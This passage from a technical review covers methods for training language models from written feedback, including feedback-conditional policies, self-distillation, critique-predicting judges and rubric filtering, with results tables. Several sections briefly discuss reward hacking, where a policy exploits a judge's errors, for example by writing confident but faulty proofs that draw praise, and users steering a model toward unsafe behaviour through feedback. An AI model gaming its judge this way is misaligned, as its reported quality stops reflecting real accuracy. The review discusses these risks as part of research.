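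Including praise for conciseness in the requested comments caused a failure of this type, in which answers shrank as training went on and the loss became unstable. Luo and colleagues suspect a feedback loop, in which short answers earn the praise and training on them makes the next answers shorter still. After they removed length-related comments from the pool, answers grew steadily longer. The researchers had to identify which compliment was causing the problem, much as they would with a faulty reward.

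### Results on reasoning tasks

Luo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, on Big-Math, a set of 251,000 math problems, and separately on WebInstruct, which covers many subjects. All the feedback came from GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, not from people. For each answer, it wrote a casual remark in the style of a user, a summary in the style of a professional reviewer, and a score from 0 to 10. In the main experiments, the researchers trained the feedback-conditional policy on the reviewer summaries and used the scores for GRPO.

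The table gives average accuracy in percent. The last column is IFEval, a test of instruction following that none of the models trained for.

| Training | Math (five tests) | General reasoning (three tests) | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0 | 38.7 | 36.8 |
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | 30.4 | 44.6 | 37.5 |
| Feedback-conditional, offline only | 28.8 | 43.5 | 38.6 |
| GRPO | 38.4 | 43.9 | 38.5 |
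| Rejection sampling, then GRPO | 37.1 | 47.5 | 38.8 |
| Feedback-conditional, offline and online | 38.7 | 47.8 | 39.0 |

With offline training alone, conditioning on comments did slightly worse than filtering for correct answers. With the online stage added, it about matched the best scalar method on each set of tests. Its leads of 0.3 points are too small to mean much. Two of the five math tests are AIME competitions with 30 problems each, so one more correct answer on either would raise the math average by 0.67 points. On general reasoning, its clear lead over plain GRPO nearly disappears when GRPO also starts with an offline stage.

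Training settings mattered more than the choice between comments and scores. The 38.7% on math came from batches of 2,048 prompts with four updates per batch. With 512 prompts and one update, the same method reached 35.3%. Luo and colleagues ran their ablations from that lower starting point:

| Change | Average math accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 35.3 |
| Casual user remarks in place of reviewer summaries | 32.8 |
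| Different praise for each answer to the same prompt | 34.1 |
| A different set of problems for the online stage | 34.3 |
| A loss corrected for length bias | 36.0 |
| Batches half the size | 37.7 |

The casual remarks express little except satisfaction or confusion, yet training on them beat the starting model by 5.8 points. Vague feedback is evidently enough to produce much of the gain on problems with a definite answer.

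Luo and colleagues also trained the same model to write GPT-5-nano's critiques rather than read them, a method called critique fine-tuning. Its math accuracy fell from 27.0% to 9.1%. They attribute the drop to the coarseness of the critiques and note that the method can work well with detailed ones. RDPO doesn't rely on the written rationale alone, because its loss also includes the preference.

The policy responds to the comment in its input. On MATH500, a set of 500 problems, the offline policy got 68.5% right under a comment that praised accurate and clear reasoning, and 17.1% under one that called the answer incoherent. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a version without this training, stayed between 76.2% and 77.5% whatever the comment. The starting model had scored 63.8%, so the policy gained about 5 points under praise and lost about 47 under harsh criticism, which means it had mostly learned to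 answer badly when the comment was negative.

The policy also learned features of answers that tend to accompany a comment. Under a comment that mentioned superfluous code, 74.3% of answers contained code, compared with 22.7% under praise. Accuracy fell to 53.9%, although that comment also called the answer correct. The comment about incoherence didn't mention code, yet 55.6% of answers under it contained code. Answers containing code probably tended to receive harsh comments in the training data, so the policy would have learned code as a surface feature of criticized answers.

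Luo and colleagues also argue that their method resists reward hacking, the exploitation of a judge's errors. Late in training, GPT-5-nano scored GRPO's answers higher than their method's, although the two were about equally accurate. This is weak evidence because GPT-5-nano also assessed clarity and completeness, so GRPO's answers may simply have been clearer, and the higher scores came with no visible loss of accuracy.

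The claim that the method needs no verifier, scalar or data filtering doesn't fit the experiments well. For the offline data, the team sampled eight answers to each problem, dropped problems where all eight were right or all were wrong, and kept one right and one wrong answer for each remaining problem. GPT-5-nano was given the reference answer to judge correctness, and the team then used its scores to decide which comments counted as praise.

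A bigger limitation for anyone interested in reasons is that the experiments don't test whether a policy gains from an explanation. The instructions limited GPT-5-nano to describing answers with adjectives and adverbs, and barred it from mentioning where an answer went wrong or how to improve it. It could write "Correct but verbose" but not "A breaks the limit". The experiments therefore compare a score with a short description of several qualities.

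### Where conditioning fails

If a comment never occurs on a prompt, P(c|x) is zero and the target is undefined. A user can still request the comment "flawless", but the result depends on how the policy generalizes from milder praise. The benchmark results don't measure this generalization, because Luo and colleagues drew the requested comments from praise they had collected for training.

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, analyzed a numerical version of the problem. Their agents learn to act given a desired total reward, just as a feedback-conditional policy learns to answer given a desired comment. Under certain assumptions, the agent's average reward falls short of the desired one by at most

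ε(1/α + 2)H².

Here α is the share of the data that achieved the desired reward, ε is the chance that an action has an unusual outcome, and H is the number of steps. With one step, rewards between 0 and 1, and ε = 0.01, the bound is 0.04 if half the data achieved the desired reward. If only 1% did, the bound is 1.02, which is too large to guarantee anything. Asking for rare praise is therefore risky even when the data contains it.

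Conditioning may also leave a good answer unlikely if it was rare to begin with. If the accurate 50-word answer had an original probability of 0.0001 instead of 0.05, with the difference going to the 90-word answer, conditioning would raise it only to about 0.002. The same effect appears in an example from Brandfonbrener and colleagues, where a good action makes up 10% of the data and succeeds 90% of the time, while a bad one makes up 90% and succeeds 10% of the time. A policy conditioned on success then picks each action half the time, since 0.1 × 0.9 equals 0.9 × 0.1. An ideal online round would raise the good action to 90%, but the online stage can't strengthen an answer that never turns up in sampling.

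More sampling doesn't help when praise depends on luck. In another of their examples, with ε set to 0.1, a safe action always earns 0.9, while a gamble earns 1 a tenth of the time and 0 otherwise. An agent conditioned on a reward of 1 always gambles, because the safe action never earns exactly 1, and its average reward is 0.1. Likewise, a model conditioned on "perfect" would choose a guess that draws that feedback one time in ten over a careful answer that always draws "correct, a bit long".

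A judge's errors have a similar effect. If GPT-5-nano tends to praise confident but faulty proofs, a policy conditioned on praise will write more of them. Luo and colleagues assume that feedback is not deceptive, but honest feedback can still be wrong. In their survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) list feedback-conditional training among the methods that preserve most of a critique's content. They warn that such methods may also teach models to follow mistaken critiques. They add that no theory yet predicts when verbal feedback will improve a policy or reduce the data needed to train it.

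*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) argues that policies trained to answer under stated feedback treat the feedback as a goal and never use it to identify which part of a failed answer was wrong. If a proof receives the comment "the third step divides by zero", the policy learns to reproduce the whole proof when given that comment, including the steps that were fine. The paper instead gives the feedback to a copy of the model, which re-evaluates each token of the failed answer. It then trains the policy, which does not see the feedback, to match that copy.

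## Distilling feedback into a policy that works without it

A feedback-conditional policy needs a comment in its input every time it answers, whereas distillation uses feedback only during training. In the word-limit example, the policy cuts its 90-word answer to 50 words when given the remark, and training makes that revision more likely in response to the prompt alone. The same model is the teacher when the feedback is in its input and the student when it isn't.

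### Revisions from human feedback

Chen, Scheurer and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, developed an early version called Imitation learning from Language Feedback (ILF), extending their 2022 work on summaries. A model answers a prompt, and a person writes what is wrong with the answer and how to fix it. A refining model then writes several revisions based on the prompt, answer and feedback. A test or a scoring model selects a good revision, and the original model trains to produce it from the prompt alone.

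For code, the team used CodeGen-Mono, a model with 6.1 billion parameters, and simple Python problems that come with tests. Annotators wrote feedback on failed programs and corrected them, which took an average of 27 minutes and cost an average of $23 per program. The team trained a copy of CodeGen-Mono on 44 of these examples to revise programs. Given human feedback on 128 other problems, the copy produced working programs for 78. Fine-tuning the original model on those 78 programs raised the share of its programs that passed the tests from 26% to 36%.

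Fine-tuning on the dataset's own solutions to the same problems gave only 22%, and on the annotators' corrections 33%. Chen and colleagues suggest the dataset's solutions were too unlike what the model would write, since more of them had a very low probability under the model. When InstructGPT, an OpenAI model, wrote both the feedback and the revisions, the result was 25% at best. This comparison replaced the refining model as well as the human feedback, so it can't show how much the human feedback contributed.

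For each of 5,000 Reddit posts, one annotator chose the better of two summaries, described the most important shortcoming of a third, and wrote an ideal summary. An OpenAI model then generated five revisions of the third summary and selected one as the best. Its pick beat a random revision 56% of the time, but the longest revision did so 65% of the time.

Human evaluators then compared each method's summaries with human-written ones. GPT-3's summaries won 31.3% of the time after fine-tuning on the revisions and 28.9% after fine-tuning on the annotators' ideal summaries. Chen and colleagues also trained a reward model on the binary preferences and used it to choose the best of 64 summaries, which beat every fine-tuned model. This method generates 64 summaries for each post, while a fine-tuned model generates one. In a separate evaluation, applying the same selection to the model trained on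 revisions gave a win rate of 50.8%, so the models seem to have learned different things from the feedback and the preferences.

### Optimizing the first answer

ILF imitates only the good revisions. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to reinforcement learning. The policy π reads a prompt x₀ and writes an answer y₀, and a feedback provider writes a critique c₀. The policy then writes a revision y₁ from an input x₁ that contains the prompt, the first answer and the critique.

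The obvious approach is to reward both answers. But a policy can earn more reward this way by getting better at following critiques, which doesn't help a user who supplies none. Song and colleagues therefore aim for the highest expected reward on the first answer:

J(π) = E[R(x₀, y)], with y drawn from π(y|x₀).

The revisions come from a different distribution, π(y|x₁). Importance weighting corrects for this by multiplying each revision's contribution by

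W = π(y₁|x₀)/π(y₁|x₁).

With this weight, training on revisions gives the correct gradient of J on average, but the estimate can be extremely noisy. In the word-limit example, suppose the accurate 50-word answer has a probability of 5% without the critique and 80% with it, while the 90-word answer has a probability of 70% without it and 2% with it. The good revision gets a weight of 0.06 and the overlong one a weight of 35. The weights undo the teacher's improvement, and a few unusual revisions dominate the update. Long answers make this worse because W is a product over tokens. If each of 200 tokens is 5% less likely without the critique, W is about 0.00004.

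Limiting the size of the weights reduces the noise but makes the gradient slightly wrong. Song and colleagues found that training was still unstable, and dropped the weights altogether. Each update then follows

A · ∇log π(y₁|x₀),

where A is the revision's reward minus a baseline. A positive A makes the revision more likely as a first answer, and a negative A makes it less likely. This is no longer the exact gradient of J. It is closer to imitating the teacher, with more weight on revisions that score above the baseline.

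GRPO would normally use the average reward of the revisions as the baseline, which fails when the critiques work well. If every revision in a group is right, each reward equals the average, so the advantage A is zero and the student learns nothing, however poor its first answers were. With eight revisions that are each right 95% of the time, this happens in 66% of groups. Song and colleagues instead subtract the average reward of the first answers. If a quarter of the first answers were right, every correct revision gets A = 0.75, and this value shrinks only as the student's first answers improve.

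When all the first answers fail, this baseline is zero and the update is the same as imitating the correct revisions, much as in ILF. When some succeed, wrong revisions get a negative A, so training also makes the policy less likely to produce them. In tests on logic puzzles and mathematics, the method did better than imitating correct revisions alone.

### Predicting the critique

Song and colleagues also tried training the policy to write the critique of its own answer. Their objective is the total reward over both turns minus

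λ · E[−log π(c|x, y)],

where c is the critique and λ sets the strength of the added term. Like RDPO's rationale term, this is ordinary next-word training, but the critiques concern the policy's own latest answers.

The argument for training a policy to predict critiques starts with how rare success can be. A policy that solves one problem in a thousand needs about a thousand attempts to get a single reward, while every failed attempt can receive a critique. Song and colleagues prove, for a simplified model early in training, that predicting critiques can also teach internal features that reward alone leaves almost unchanged. *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters (2026)* reports only modest gains from a teacher that just reads feedback, and proposes also training the model to predict that feedback.

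A policy trained this way can also critique and revise its own answers after training. This raised accuracy further on logic puzzles and mathematics, though the gains levelled off after a few rounds.

### Results against scalar rewards

The student in these experiments was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and a much larger model, Qwen3-235B, wrote all the critiques. The table shows results for the student's first answers, written without feedback. The first six rows give accuracy in percent. For the two writing tests, language models scored the answers from 1 to 10. DAPO and DeepMath are sets of training problems.

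| Test | Before training | GRPO, one turn | GRPO, two turns | Self-distillation | Critique prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic) | 5.8 | 37.3 | 35.2 | 80.2 | 88.0 |
| Binary Matrix (puzzle) | 0.1 | 12.5 | 95.0 | 97.6 | 97.8 |
| Shortest Path (puzzle) | 3.4 | 38.5 | 38.4 | 83.0 | 90.5 |
| MATH500, trained on DAPO | 37.6 | 52.6 | 52.3 | 54.8 | 56.7 |
| MATH500, trained on DeepMath | 37.6 | 55.8 | 57.8 | 59.8 | 63.6 |
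| AIME24, trained on DAPO | 2.5 | 5.8 | 2.5 | 8.8 | 8.3 |
| LitBench (stories) | 4.20 | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |
| WritingBench | 5.71 | 5.92 | 6.29 | 6.71 | 6.39 |

Both methods beat GRPO on every test, by a wide margin on two of the puzzles and by a few points in mathematics. Two-turn GRPO, which uses the critiques but has no special objective for the first answer, mostly did no better than one-turn GRPO. It did much better on Binary Matrix, where the new methods beat it by less than three points.

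To check whether the content of the critiques mattered, the team replaced them with a sentence stating only whether the previous answer was correct. Self-distillation then did worse on both logic puzzles and mathematics, so the critiques evidently contribute something beyond the verdict. But they came from a model with nearly thirty times as many parameters as the student and may include knowledge the student lacks, so part of the gain may come from being taught by a stronger model. A human expert's critique could help in the same way, though the experiment doesn't test this.

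### Scoring the old answer again

A teacher doesn't have to write a revision. In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, it only re-evaluates the student's original answer, giving each token the value

log π(token | prompt, feedback, earlier tokens) − log π(token | prompt, earlier tokens).

If adding the feedback to the model's context lowers a token's probability from 0.4 to 0.1, the token's value is −1.39, and training makes it less likely. Tokens whose probability barely changes get values near zero. In the 90-word answer, training might penalize the words that open an unnecessary second example. GRPO would give every token in the answer the same value.

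The method, SDPO, scored 48.8% on recent programming problems from LiveCodeBench, compared with 41.2% for GRPO. The feedback consisted of error messages and failed tests, plus a correct program if the model had found one in another attempt. Fine-tuning on the teacher's successful revisions, as ILF does, scored 42.7% and needed twice as many generated answers.

The team also averaged the token values into one number per answer, which still beat GRPO but did worse than using the separate values. So reducing textual feedback to a single score kept part of its benefit, provided the score came from a model that had read the text.

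*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter et al., 2026) applied SDPO to feedback from people. In 14,000 real chatbot conversations, it treated each user's next message as feedback on the previous answer. A message such as "I said YES or NO only" works as a critique, though most of the messages were not written as critiques. Training Qwen3-8B on these conversations raised its length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 49.3% to 51.9% and its IFEval score from 83.9% to 85.0%. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval but lost 1.2 on hard mathematics and coding prompts.

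These conversations were filtered for signs of feedback, such as complaints and requests for changes. With unfiltered conversations, the AlpacaEval gain for Qwen3-8B shrank from 2.6 points to 1.4. Unrelated follow-ups do little harm. For example, if a user receives an email draft and then asks for 27 × 4, the request barely changes the probability of any word in the draft. Manipulative users are a bigger problem because, as Kleine Buening and colleagues warn, the method can't distinguish a fair correction from an attempt to steer the model toward unsafe behavior.

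### Training the teacher

SDPO relies on the model's existing ability to use feedback. *Learning from Language Feedback via Variational Policy Distillation* (Li, Nijkamp and colleagues, 2026) trains that ability too. The teacher reads the critique of each answer and learns to give correct answers a higher probability than the student does, and incorrect answers a lower one. The student then learns to match the teacher on answers the student generates. In the main experiments, the teacher is updated once for every five student updates.

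On LiveCodeBench, this method reached 49.6%, against 47.3% for SDPO and 45.6% for GRPO. SDPO led GRPO by only 1.7 points, compared with 7.6 in the original SDPO experiments, which suggests that much of the original lead depends on how well each method is tuned. The new method's margins were larger on science questions, where it reached 78.1% with Qwen3-8B writing its own critiques, against 74.9% for SDPO and 73.1% for GRPO.

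GRPO still did better on hard mathematics, where both SDPO and the new method eventually collapsed. Li and colleagues suspect that imprecise critiques push the student toward flawed steps. The type of feedback may matter a great deal. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026), a review of self-distillation for mathematics, describes an experiment by Kara and Ersoy in which a critic model copied the student's correct steps word for word and rewrote only the wrong ones. A student whose teacher read this feedback was 16.1 points more accurate than one trained with GRPO, and 5.3 points more accurate than one whose teacher read a reference solution. The teacher that read the reference solution changed its probabilities at every token, including those in steps that were already correct.

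### When the student lacks the teacher's information

A revision written in response to feedback may open with "You're right, I've cut this to 50 words." A policy that imitates it will apologize for a mistake nobody has mentioned. A filter could remove such phrases, but answers can depend on feedback in less visible ways. A teacher model that has seen the solution to a problem has no need to express doubt or check its work, and a student model may learn to sound just as confident without having seen the solution. Robert and Qader report work by Kaur and colleagues in which learning from such a teacher lowered the accuracy of models trained to reason at length by up to 17% in relative terms. The students used fewer words such as "wait" and "maybe", which often mark the point where a model reconsiders.

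Shorter reasoning does not always reduce accuracy. On science questions and tool use, SDPO's answers were on average less than a third as long as GRPO's and usually more accurate.

*DemoPSD (2026)* explains why the problem may appear late in training. As long as the hidden information affects the teacher's next word, a student without it can't match the teacher exactly. Early on, the teacher's general advice dominates and the student improves. Later, most of the remaining difference between them comes from the hidden information, and the student starts to predict it from accidental features of the prompt.

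Even a teacher that always succeeds may teach the student nothing, as a small example in *PAST (2026)* shows. An answer is a string of T coin flips, and a checker accepts it only if all the flips match. A student that flips at random succeeds with probability 2/2ᵀ, or about 0.2% for ten flips. The teacher knows the last flip of the student's attempt and repeats it at every position, so it always succeeds. But the student can't see that flip in advance. Averaged over the student's attempts, the teacher's advice at each position is heads half the time and tails half the time. The student already does this, so training changes nothing.

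That result applies to a teacher that scores the student's own answers. If the teacher wrote complete revisions, the student would train on strings of all heads and all tails, and could learn to repeat its first flip. Revisions can therefore teach some strategies that token-by-token scoring misses, even though scoring worked better on LiveCodeBench.

The damage depends on what the teacher sees. *DOPD (2026)* compared several kinds of help for a teacher larger than its student. Giving the teacher hints about the steps, without the detailed working, raised the student's score by 8.3 points compared with giving it no help. When the teacher saw only the final answer, the student did worse than when the teacher had no help. Leakage isn't inevitable. *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models (2026)* measured how often a student's outputs revealed information that only its teacher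 had seen. On TauBench, a test of customer-service agents, the proportion did not rise during training.

### Feedback the model cannot use

Distilling feedback requires a teacher model that can use it to improve an output. Before it was trained to revise code, CodeGen-Mono fixed 2.0% of failed programs per attempt when given the human feedback, and 0.4% when given feedback meant for other programs. Training raised the rate to 19%, but the trained model did worse as the feedback covered more bugs.

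SDPO also depends on the model's ability. Its advantage over GRPO grew with model size, and it did worse than GRPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Li and colleagues found that SDPO's accuracy fell almost to zero on a model that had not been trained to follow instructions. Even a large model may not benefit from feedback. In *Surprisal-Guided Selection (2026)*, a 120-billion-parameter model wrote code for graphics processors and received error messages and running times. It solved 26.3% of tasks when its teacher saw this feedback and 30.4% when the teacher saw only the prompt. The results varied widely between runs, but feedback did not help in any of the three.

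A capable teacher can also move too far from its student. The SDPO team tested a teacher that always used the student's latest weights, and training eventually diverged, with a best accuracy of 36.1%. A teacher held close to its original version reached 50.6%. Li and colleagues kept the teacher close to the current student and found that anchoring it to the original model made training unstable. The two teams disagree about which model the teacher should stay close to, but both needed to limit how far it could move.

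### Preferred critiques and useful critiques

In *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) found that the critiques people like best often don't produce the best revisions. They trained critic models in two ways. One method rewarded critiques that a language model preferred when it compared them directly. The other scored each critique by its critique utility, the share of resulting revisions that a language model preferred to the original answer, with ties counting half.

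Human evaluators then compared the critic trained on utility with three others, using 200 answers. They judged both the critiques and the revisions that LLaMA-2-7B-Chat wrote from them. Each figure is the utility-trained critic's win percentage minus its loss percentage.

| Compared with | Critiques | Revisions |
|---|---|---|
| The same model, untrained | +31.0 | +22.5 |
| LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct | +50.5 | +19.5 |
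| The same model, trained on preferred critiques | +8.5 | +20.5 |

The evaluators liked the other three critics' critiques to very different degrees, but the revisions based on them were about equally good. Training on preferred critiques made the critiques more appealing but no more useful. On question answering, the evaluators even preferred the resulting critiques to the utility-trained critic's, but they preferred the revisions based on the utility-trained critic's critiques.

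A larger test judged by GPT-4 gave a similar result. Revisions beat the original answers 72.6% of the time without a critique, 72.9% with critiques from the preference-trained critic, and 84.3% with critiques from the utility-trained critic.

Yu and colleagues found that the preference-trained critic wrote more thorough analyses but often made vague suggestions. Rationales in preference datasets, which annotators write to justify a choice, vary in the same way. Some, such as "A breaks the limit", also tell a model what to change, while others, such as "B is clearer and more engaging", don't. However, LLaMA-2-7B-Chat is a weak model, and a stronger one might make better use of a thorough critique that doesn't spell out the fix.

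## Turning explanations into scores: judges that read or write a critique first

Unlike distillation, which lets a critique change the policy directly, ordinary reinforcement learning can use an explanation only to improve a score. Because people can't comment on every answer a policy writes, most of the designs below get explanations from a model or train a judge that can work from the answer alone. A rubric is a list of grading criteria.

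| Design | What the judge learns from | Output | Needed to score a new answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A language model rescales a human rating | no training | a score from 0 to 100 | a human rating and explanation |
| The judge reads a critique | preference labels and critiques | one score | a critique from another model |
| The judge reads a rubric and may reject it | preference labels, helpful and misleading rubrics | a verdict | a rubric from another model |
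| The judge writes a critique, then scores the answer | preference labels and critiques | a critique and a score | the prompt and answer |
| The judge rewrites the answer | chosen and rejected answers | a score for each token | the prompt and answer |

### Rescaling a human rating

Two annotators can notice the same fault in an answer and still rate it differently. *Using Natural Language Explanations to Rescale Human Judgments* (Wadhwa, Chen and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to put such ratings on a common scale. Five crowdworkers judged each answer to a question about a news article. Each worker marked the answer as complete or as missing minor, major or all information, listed the missing sentences, and explained their choice.

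GPT-4 then received the article, the label, the explanation, the missing sentences and a rubric. The rubric set deductions of 5 to 30 points for minor omissions, at least 40 for a major one, and more than 50 if the answer contained less than half of the correct information. The prompt left out the answer, so GPT-4 had to base the score on the annotator's remarks. Wadhwa and colleagues wrote the rubric after reading a collection of explanations, so a team can change its grading standard without hiring the annotators again.

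Three experts applied the same rubric by hand to 145 judgments. GPT-4's scores differed from the experts' average by 8.1 points on average with the rubric and 12.9 points without it. Fixed values for the four labels (100, 70, 30 and 0) were off by 10.1 points. When the researchers instead gave every judgment the average GPT-4 score for its label, the error was 8.4 points. Most of the improvement over fixed values came from better spacing between the labels, and the individual explanations contributed only 0.3 points.

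The explanations should matter most for ranking judgments that share a label. Kendall's τ measures how well two rankings agree, with 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. Between GPT-4 and the experts, τ was 0.45 for answers missing minor information and 0.20 for those missing major information. Pairs of experts agreed with each other about as well (0.51 to 0.62 for minor, 0.16 to 0.25 for major). But counting the missing sentences gave 0.49 and 0.35, so the explanations did not improve on this simpler annotation.

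Rescaling hardly changed agreement between crowdworkers, with an average τ of 0.33 before and 0.32 after. Wadhwa and colleagues consider this a success, because they wanted to preserve real differences of opinion. They suggest using the scores in reinforcement learning from human feedback but don't test this. Since the method needs a person's explanation for every answer, a developer would first have to train a scalar reward model on the scores.

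### Giving the judge a critique to read

Ye, Greenlee-Scott and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques*, had a language model write the explanations. The critic model receives the prompt and one answer, and comments on qualities such as correctness and helpfulness. It doesn't receive the human label, so its critique can't leak that label. A scalar reward model then reads the prompt x, the answer y and the critique c, and returns a score r(x, y, c). The reward model is trained with the Bradley-Terry loss, with an added margin for pairs in which the annotator had a stronger preference.

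The team trained judges on 5,000 human-labeled pairs, using six critics and three starting models. The table shows percent accuracy on RewardBench's reasoning and coding pairs.

| Source of critiques | LLaMA2-7B base | Command-35B base | Command R (35B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5 | 71.8 | 90.3 |
| LLaMA2-7B-Chat | 43.1 | 73.9 | 74.5 |
| Command R | 58.8 | 78.7 | 87.9 |
| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | 66.8 | 71.9 | 84.3 |
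| LLaMA2-70B-Chat | 66.5 | 79.1 | 84.5 |
| Command R+ | 69.9 | 81.4 | 72.8 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 75.0 | 85.3 | 87.1 |

For the two base models, stronger critics mostly produced better judges. The weakest critic made the smallest judge much less accurate, with scores between 39% and 57% across the four categories of RewardBench, close to guessing. Command R had already learned from a large amount of preference data, and every set of critiques lowered its accuracy on reasoning. But GPT-4 Turbo's critiques raised its accuracy on trick questions from 73.9% to 82.5%.

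Critiques can also make up for a shortage of labels. In a scaling test, 5,000 pairs with critiques from Command R+ worked about as well as 90,000 pairs without critiques, and 5,000 pairs with critiques from GPT-4 Turbo worked better than 200,000 without. Ye and colleagues conclude that one good critique is worth about 40 ordinary pairs. This ratio leaves out the critiques needed after training, when the critic must still comment on every answer. With 200,000 training pairs, Command R+'s critiques no longer made much difference.

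A judge that reads GPT-4 Turbo's critiques may simply be reproducing GPT-4 Turbo's own judgment of the answers. To test this, Ye and colleagues had Command R+ score answers directly from 0 to 10. It gave the better answer a higher score in 6.7% of reasoning pairs, or 36.9% when it wrote a critique first. The Command-35B judge that read Command R+'s critiques reached 81.4%. Ye and colleagues take this as evidence that critiques do more than pass on the critic's own judgment. However, scores on such a coarse scale often tie, and a tie counted as a failure. This probably explains much of why the 6.7% figure is so low, so the test underestimates how well the critic can judge answers.

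### Training a judge to reject bad rubrics

Weak critiques can do harm, so a judge needs some way to ignore them. In *C2*, Kawabata and Sugawara (2026) trained judges to do this with rubrics instead of critiques. Each rubric is a checklist of yes-or-no questions with some reasoning behind them. For the word-limit pair, one question might be whether each reply has at most 60 words. On 300 difficult pairs, a judge based on Qwen3-8B was right 61.0% of the time without a rubric. Rubrics that GPT-5 rated highly raised this to 74.7%, and poorly rated ones lowered it to 49.3%.

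C2 needs only preference labels to sort rubrics into helpful and misleading ones. A base model judges each pair, and its margin is

m = log p(correct verdict) − log p(wrong verdict).

Let m₀ be the margin without a rubric and m₁ the margin with one. The rubric is helpful if m₁ > max(0, m₀) and misleading if m₁ < min(0, m₀). Suppose the model gives reply B, the right choice, a 60% chance without a rubric, so m₀ is 0.41. If a rubric about the word limit raises the chance to 90%, m₁ is 2.20 and the rubric is helpful. If a rubric that requires a full explanation lowers the chance to 30%, m₁ is −0.85 and the rubric is misleading. If the chance falls only to 55%, the rubric is neither.

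C2 has the base model write 16 rubrics for each pair and keeps the most helpful and the most misleading. DPO then trains one copy of the model to write helpful rubrics. GRPO trains another copy as the judge, rewarding it for reaching the right verdict and for correctly identifying the rubric as helpful or misleading. When scoring new answers, the judge first assesses the rubric. If it finds the rubric misleading, it starts again without one.

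Across four tests of judges, the Qwen3-8B version of C2 averaged 78.5%, compared with 74.7% for a judge trained with GRPO without rubrics. Giving that judge rubrics from an untrained copy of the base model raised the average only to 75.6%. With the weaker Tulu3-8B, such rubrics lowered accuracy from 55.0% to 52.8%, while C2 raised it to 58.3%. C2 uses about 2.5 times as much computation per judgment as the judge without rubrics, but it stayed ahead when that judge used the same amount of computation for repeated votes.

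Kawabata and Sugawara also varied the share of good rubrics from 90% to 10%. The accuracy of the ordinary Qwen3-8B judge fell from 73% to 52%, while C2's fell from 76% to 70%. In a separate test, leaving misleading rubrics out of training hurt more than removing any other component. With mostly good rubrics, the Tulu3 version of C2 did slightly worse than the ordinary Tulu3 judge, perhaps because it rejected some useful rubrics.

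"Helpful" here means only that a rubric moves the judge toward the label. C2 therefore has the same ambiguity as the word-limit pair, and could keep a rubric that only checks which reply is shorter.

### Writing the critique before the score

A judge that writes its own critiques doesn't need a second model. Ankner, Paul and colleagues (2024), in *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models*, kept the layer of a language model that predicts words and added one that outputs a score. The judge reads a prompt and an answer, writes a critique, and then computes r(x, y, c) from all three. The loss has two parts:

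L = −log σ(r(x, y_w, c_w) − r(x, y_l, c_l)) − λ[log p(c_w|x, y_w) + log p(c_l|x, y_l)].

Here c_w and c_l are the critiques of the chosen and rejected answers. The first term is the Bradley-Terry loss, and the second, weighted by λ, trains the judge to write critiques. It resembles RDPO's rationale term, but RDPO gives the model the verdict before it writes, whereas this judge gets one answer and no verdict.

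Llama-3.1-405B wrote the critiques and decided which answer in each pair was better. Ankner and colleagues say human critiques would be ideal and used the larger model as an approximation, so the results show how well a smaller judge can learn from a larger one. On RewardBench, judges that wrote critiques had higher average accuracy than scalar reward models of the same size, by 4.65 percentage points at 8 billion parameters and 5.84 at 70 billion. When each judge chose the best of 16 answers to each prompt in ArenaHard, a set of difficult user requests, the gains in win rate were smaller, at 1.84 points for the 8-billion-parameter judge and 0.89 for the 70-billion-parameter one.

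The judge first learns to imitate the larger model's critiques. It then writes its own critiques of all the training answers, and these replace the larger model's critiques. Finally, the judge trains on the two-part loss with its own critiques.

The second step avoids a mismatch between the critiques the scoring layer is trained on and the ones it receives in use. Suppose it were trained on critiques from the larger model, and that model always counted words correctly, so that "over the limit" reliably meant a bad answer. The scoring layer would learn to rely on that phrase. In use, the critiques come from the smaller judge, which sometimes miscounts, and the scoring layer would not have learned how often. Training on the judge's own critiques includes these errors from the start.

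Skipping this step lowered RewardBench accuracy by 5.60 points for the 8-billion-parameter judge and 3.03 for the larger one. The smaller judge lost more than it had gained by writing critiques, so it ended up about a point below the scalar reward model. When choosing among 16 answers, both judges trained on the given critiques did worse than their scalar counterparts. A judge that writes critiques can therefore do worse than one that doesn't, even if it learned from excellent examples.

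Some judges that write can produce a score without a separate scoring layer. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of learning from rewards, describes GenRM, which answers a question such as "Is the answer correct?" and uses the probability of the word "Yes" as the score.

### Short notes from annotators

In *MM-RLHF*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a similar judge on human explanations. More than 50 annotators spent two months scoring and ranking answers to questions about images and videos, and gave reasons for their rankings. The judge, based on a seven-billion-parameter model, learned from the same two-part loss with λ = 1.

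The annotators' notes were accurate but short, and imitating them directly didn't help much, so the team had GPT-4o expand them into more fluent critiques, with strict instructions not to add speculation. The test had 170 pairs, drawn from about ten examples in each of five categories. The last column of the table shows the share of examples in which the judge ranked every pair correctly.

| Critiques used | Pairs ranked correctly | Examples entirely correct |
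|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 50% |
| Annotators' notes in training | 79% | 57% |
| Expanded notes in training | 85% | 67% |
| Expanded notes in training, human critiques at test time | 93% | 87% |

With so few examples, each counts for about two percentage points in the last column, so the gain from the original notes is three or four examples. Expanding the notes added about five more. GPT-4o's own opinions probably don't explain this second gain, because GPT-4o got only 50% of the examples entirely right when it acted as the judge. A short note such as "A is too long" may give the judge too little text to learn reasoning from. The experiment can't separate this effect from that of any knowledge GPT-4o added despite its instructions.

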